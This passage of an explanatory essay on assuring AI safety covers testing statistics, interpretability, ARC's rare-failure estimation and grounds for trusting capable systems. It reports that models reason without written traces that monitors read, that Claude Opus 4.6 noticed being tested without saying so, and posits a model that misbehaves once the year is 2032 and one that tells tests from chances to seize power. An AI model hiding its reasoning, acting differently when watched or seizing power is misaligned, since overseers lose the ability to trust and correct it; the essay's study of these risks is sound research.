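In a simple version, the engineers have a prior probability θ that the program has no dangerous faults at all. They assume nothing about how often it fails if it does have faults. A program with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Faulty programs therefore contribute to the expected failure rate in proportion to λe^(−λt). This is small when λ is small, because failures are then rare, and also when λ is large, because the tests would have caught them. It peaks at λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et),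 so

expected failure rate after t clean hours ≤ (1 − θ)/(θet)

For an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours, this gives:

| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults (θ) | Clean test time needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,700 years |
| 99% | 420 years |
| 99.9% | 42 years |
| 99.99% | 4 years |

Testing a hundred copies at once could cut the 42 years to five months. But the engineers would need to be 99.9 per cent sure of the program before the tests began, and that figure usually comes from judgement. Even a machine-checked proof might not justify that confidence, because the formal specification could be wrong.

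The method also helps less with some claims. Suppose the engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, and start with θ at 90 per cent. A sceptic can assume that any faulty program has a rate just above the limit, where clean tests hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. The engineers would then need about 85,000 years of testing, a quarter of what they would need with no prior evidence.

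Confidence that a system will fail very rarely has to come mostly from understanding its design. Training a neural network doesn't give its developers that understanding, so they have to develop it afterwards.

### Explaining a network after training

Flint expected this to be hard. People have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand how they work, yet programmers built search engines with billions of lines of code in a few years because they wrote the code to be understood.

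A convincing explanation may also miss the cases that matter. Flint discusses an attempt to train medical networks so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, could imitate their outputs. The tree agreed with the network on 85 to 90 per cent of test cases but gave the opposite answer on the rest, so it did not help explain what the network had done in those cases. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work Flint reviews, prefers to train models that people can read directly. She argues that many different models usually fit the data almost equally well, and that some of them are likely to be simple.

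For years, many researchers in *interpretability*, the study of the inner workings of networks, believed that networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. For example, one neuron in an image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that this mixing came mostly from flawed network designs and weak tools. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

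These figures come from different methods and models, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like comparison. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, writes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. A list of neurons and their functions is also far from an explanation of what the network will do. In a network with a million neurons, 3 per cent is 30,000, and even neurons that people understand individually can combine in unexpected ways.

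Two large research teams have moved away from the goal of a complete explanation. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's team followed with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

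Part of the reason is urgency, because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

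Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary language has proved easier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy turns a list of numbers describing the internal activity into text, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about them.

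During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these translations showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it. Because the training does not directly reward true or readable text, a passage could contain what the second copy needs and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

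### Estimating failures too rare to sample

One could try to calculate how often a network will fail in one particular way, instead of explaining the whole network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on this problem. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability of a catastrophe, given a model, a source of inputs and a precise description of the catastrophe, when that probability is too small for random sampling to find a single example.

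Hilton's team tried this on very small language models, with one to four layers. As a harmless "catastrophe", they used the model's top prediction for the next token being one particular token, such as "tree". The team chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model a billion times. They then used each method to estimate the rates with about as much computing as 100,000 runs.

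The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different source that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, an event might happen once in a billion normal inputs but once in a hundred altered ones. A hundred thousand runs would then produce about a thousand occurrences with altered inputs, but almost certainly none with normal ones. If each input that triggers the event is 10 million times as common in the altered source, each occurrence is counted as a ten-millionth of one.

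Another method split the network's internal numbers from each run into two pieces, then paired every first piece with every second piece. A hundred thousand runs give 10 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes that the two pieces vary independently. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but both did better than ordinary sampling.

Hilton still expects importance sampling to fail in the cases that matter most, because it has to find inputs that cause the failure. For example, a model might behave well until its input shows that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that didn't fit. Testers might find the rule by looking inside the model. A good estimator could help even if it cannot find the right input, because testers could randomise the details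 they can't fake and use it to estimate the probability of failure across all the variations.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes a more ambitious plan. Researchers would record each structure in a model as it formed during training, use those records and the model's weights to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate must never depend on assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour.

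An example from arithmetic illustrates this rule. Suppose we want to know whether numbers up to 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We score a number 1 if it has an even number of them and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. If 530 of 1,000 sampled numbers score 1, ordinary sampling gives an average of 0.06. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a general argument that the two scores are about equally common and that knowing one number's score is almost no help in predicting the next. It uses the 1,000 known scores and assumes the rest average zero, which gives about 0.00000006. If the argument is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and the remedy is to find a better argument.

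For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an estimator that beats sampling on average. Trained networks are much harder because training gives their weights structure, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer could learn nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could end up scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so the plan starts during training. Training a model against the estimate also selects for the estimator's mistakes, and the estimator would have to withstand that pressure.

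### Reasons for trusting a powerful AI system

Suppose developers are about to let a very capable AI system act on its own, and say they are at least 50 per cent confident that the result will be good. One alignment researcher sorts their possible reasons into roughly three kinds. They may have checked the system's plan and found it sound, they may understand its reasoning well enough to know that it aims at a good result, or they may have watched it succeed at many similar tasks.

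The researcher doubts that any of these would be enough. A plan might include a long DNA sequence whose effects no human could work out. Or the plan might be to run experiments and then decide what to do next, so approving it would mean trusting all the system's later decisions. A good record helps only if the earlier tasks resemble the new one, and a capable system could probably tell a test from a real chance to seize power. Understanding the system's reasoning seems the least hopeless of the three, but developers train these systems without knowing much about how they work.

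This pessimism assumes that an early system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If capabilities and responsibilities grow gradually, each task is more like the last, so a system's track record is better evidence of how it will handle the next one.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, and compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although models that recognise a test might be expected to behave better in it. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The scores were therefore useful for comparing models but unreliable as estimates of how often a model would misbehave.

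A good record is also weaker evidence if training changes behaviour only in situations like those it covered. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on advice to users improved Claude's conduct in very different dilemmas. But Lindsey, writing seven months later at the same company, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, because some of the training data in Kutasov's experiments carried over to new situations far better than the rest. Until developers can predict which training will carry over, they have to gather new evidence each time they give a model a new kind of work.
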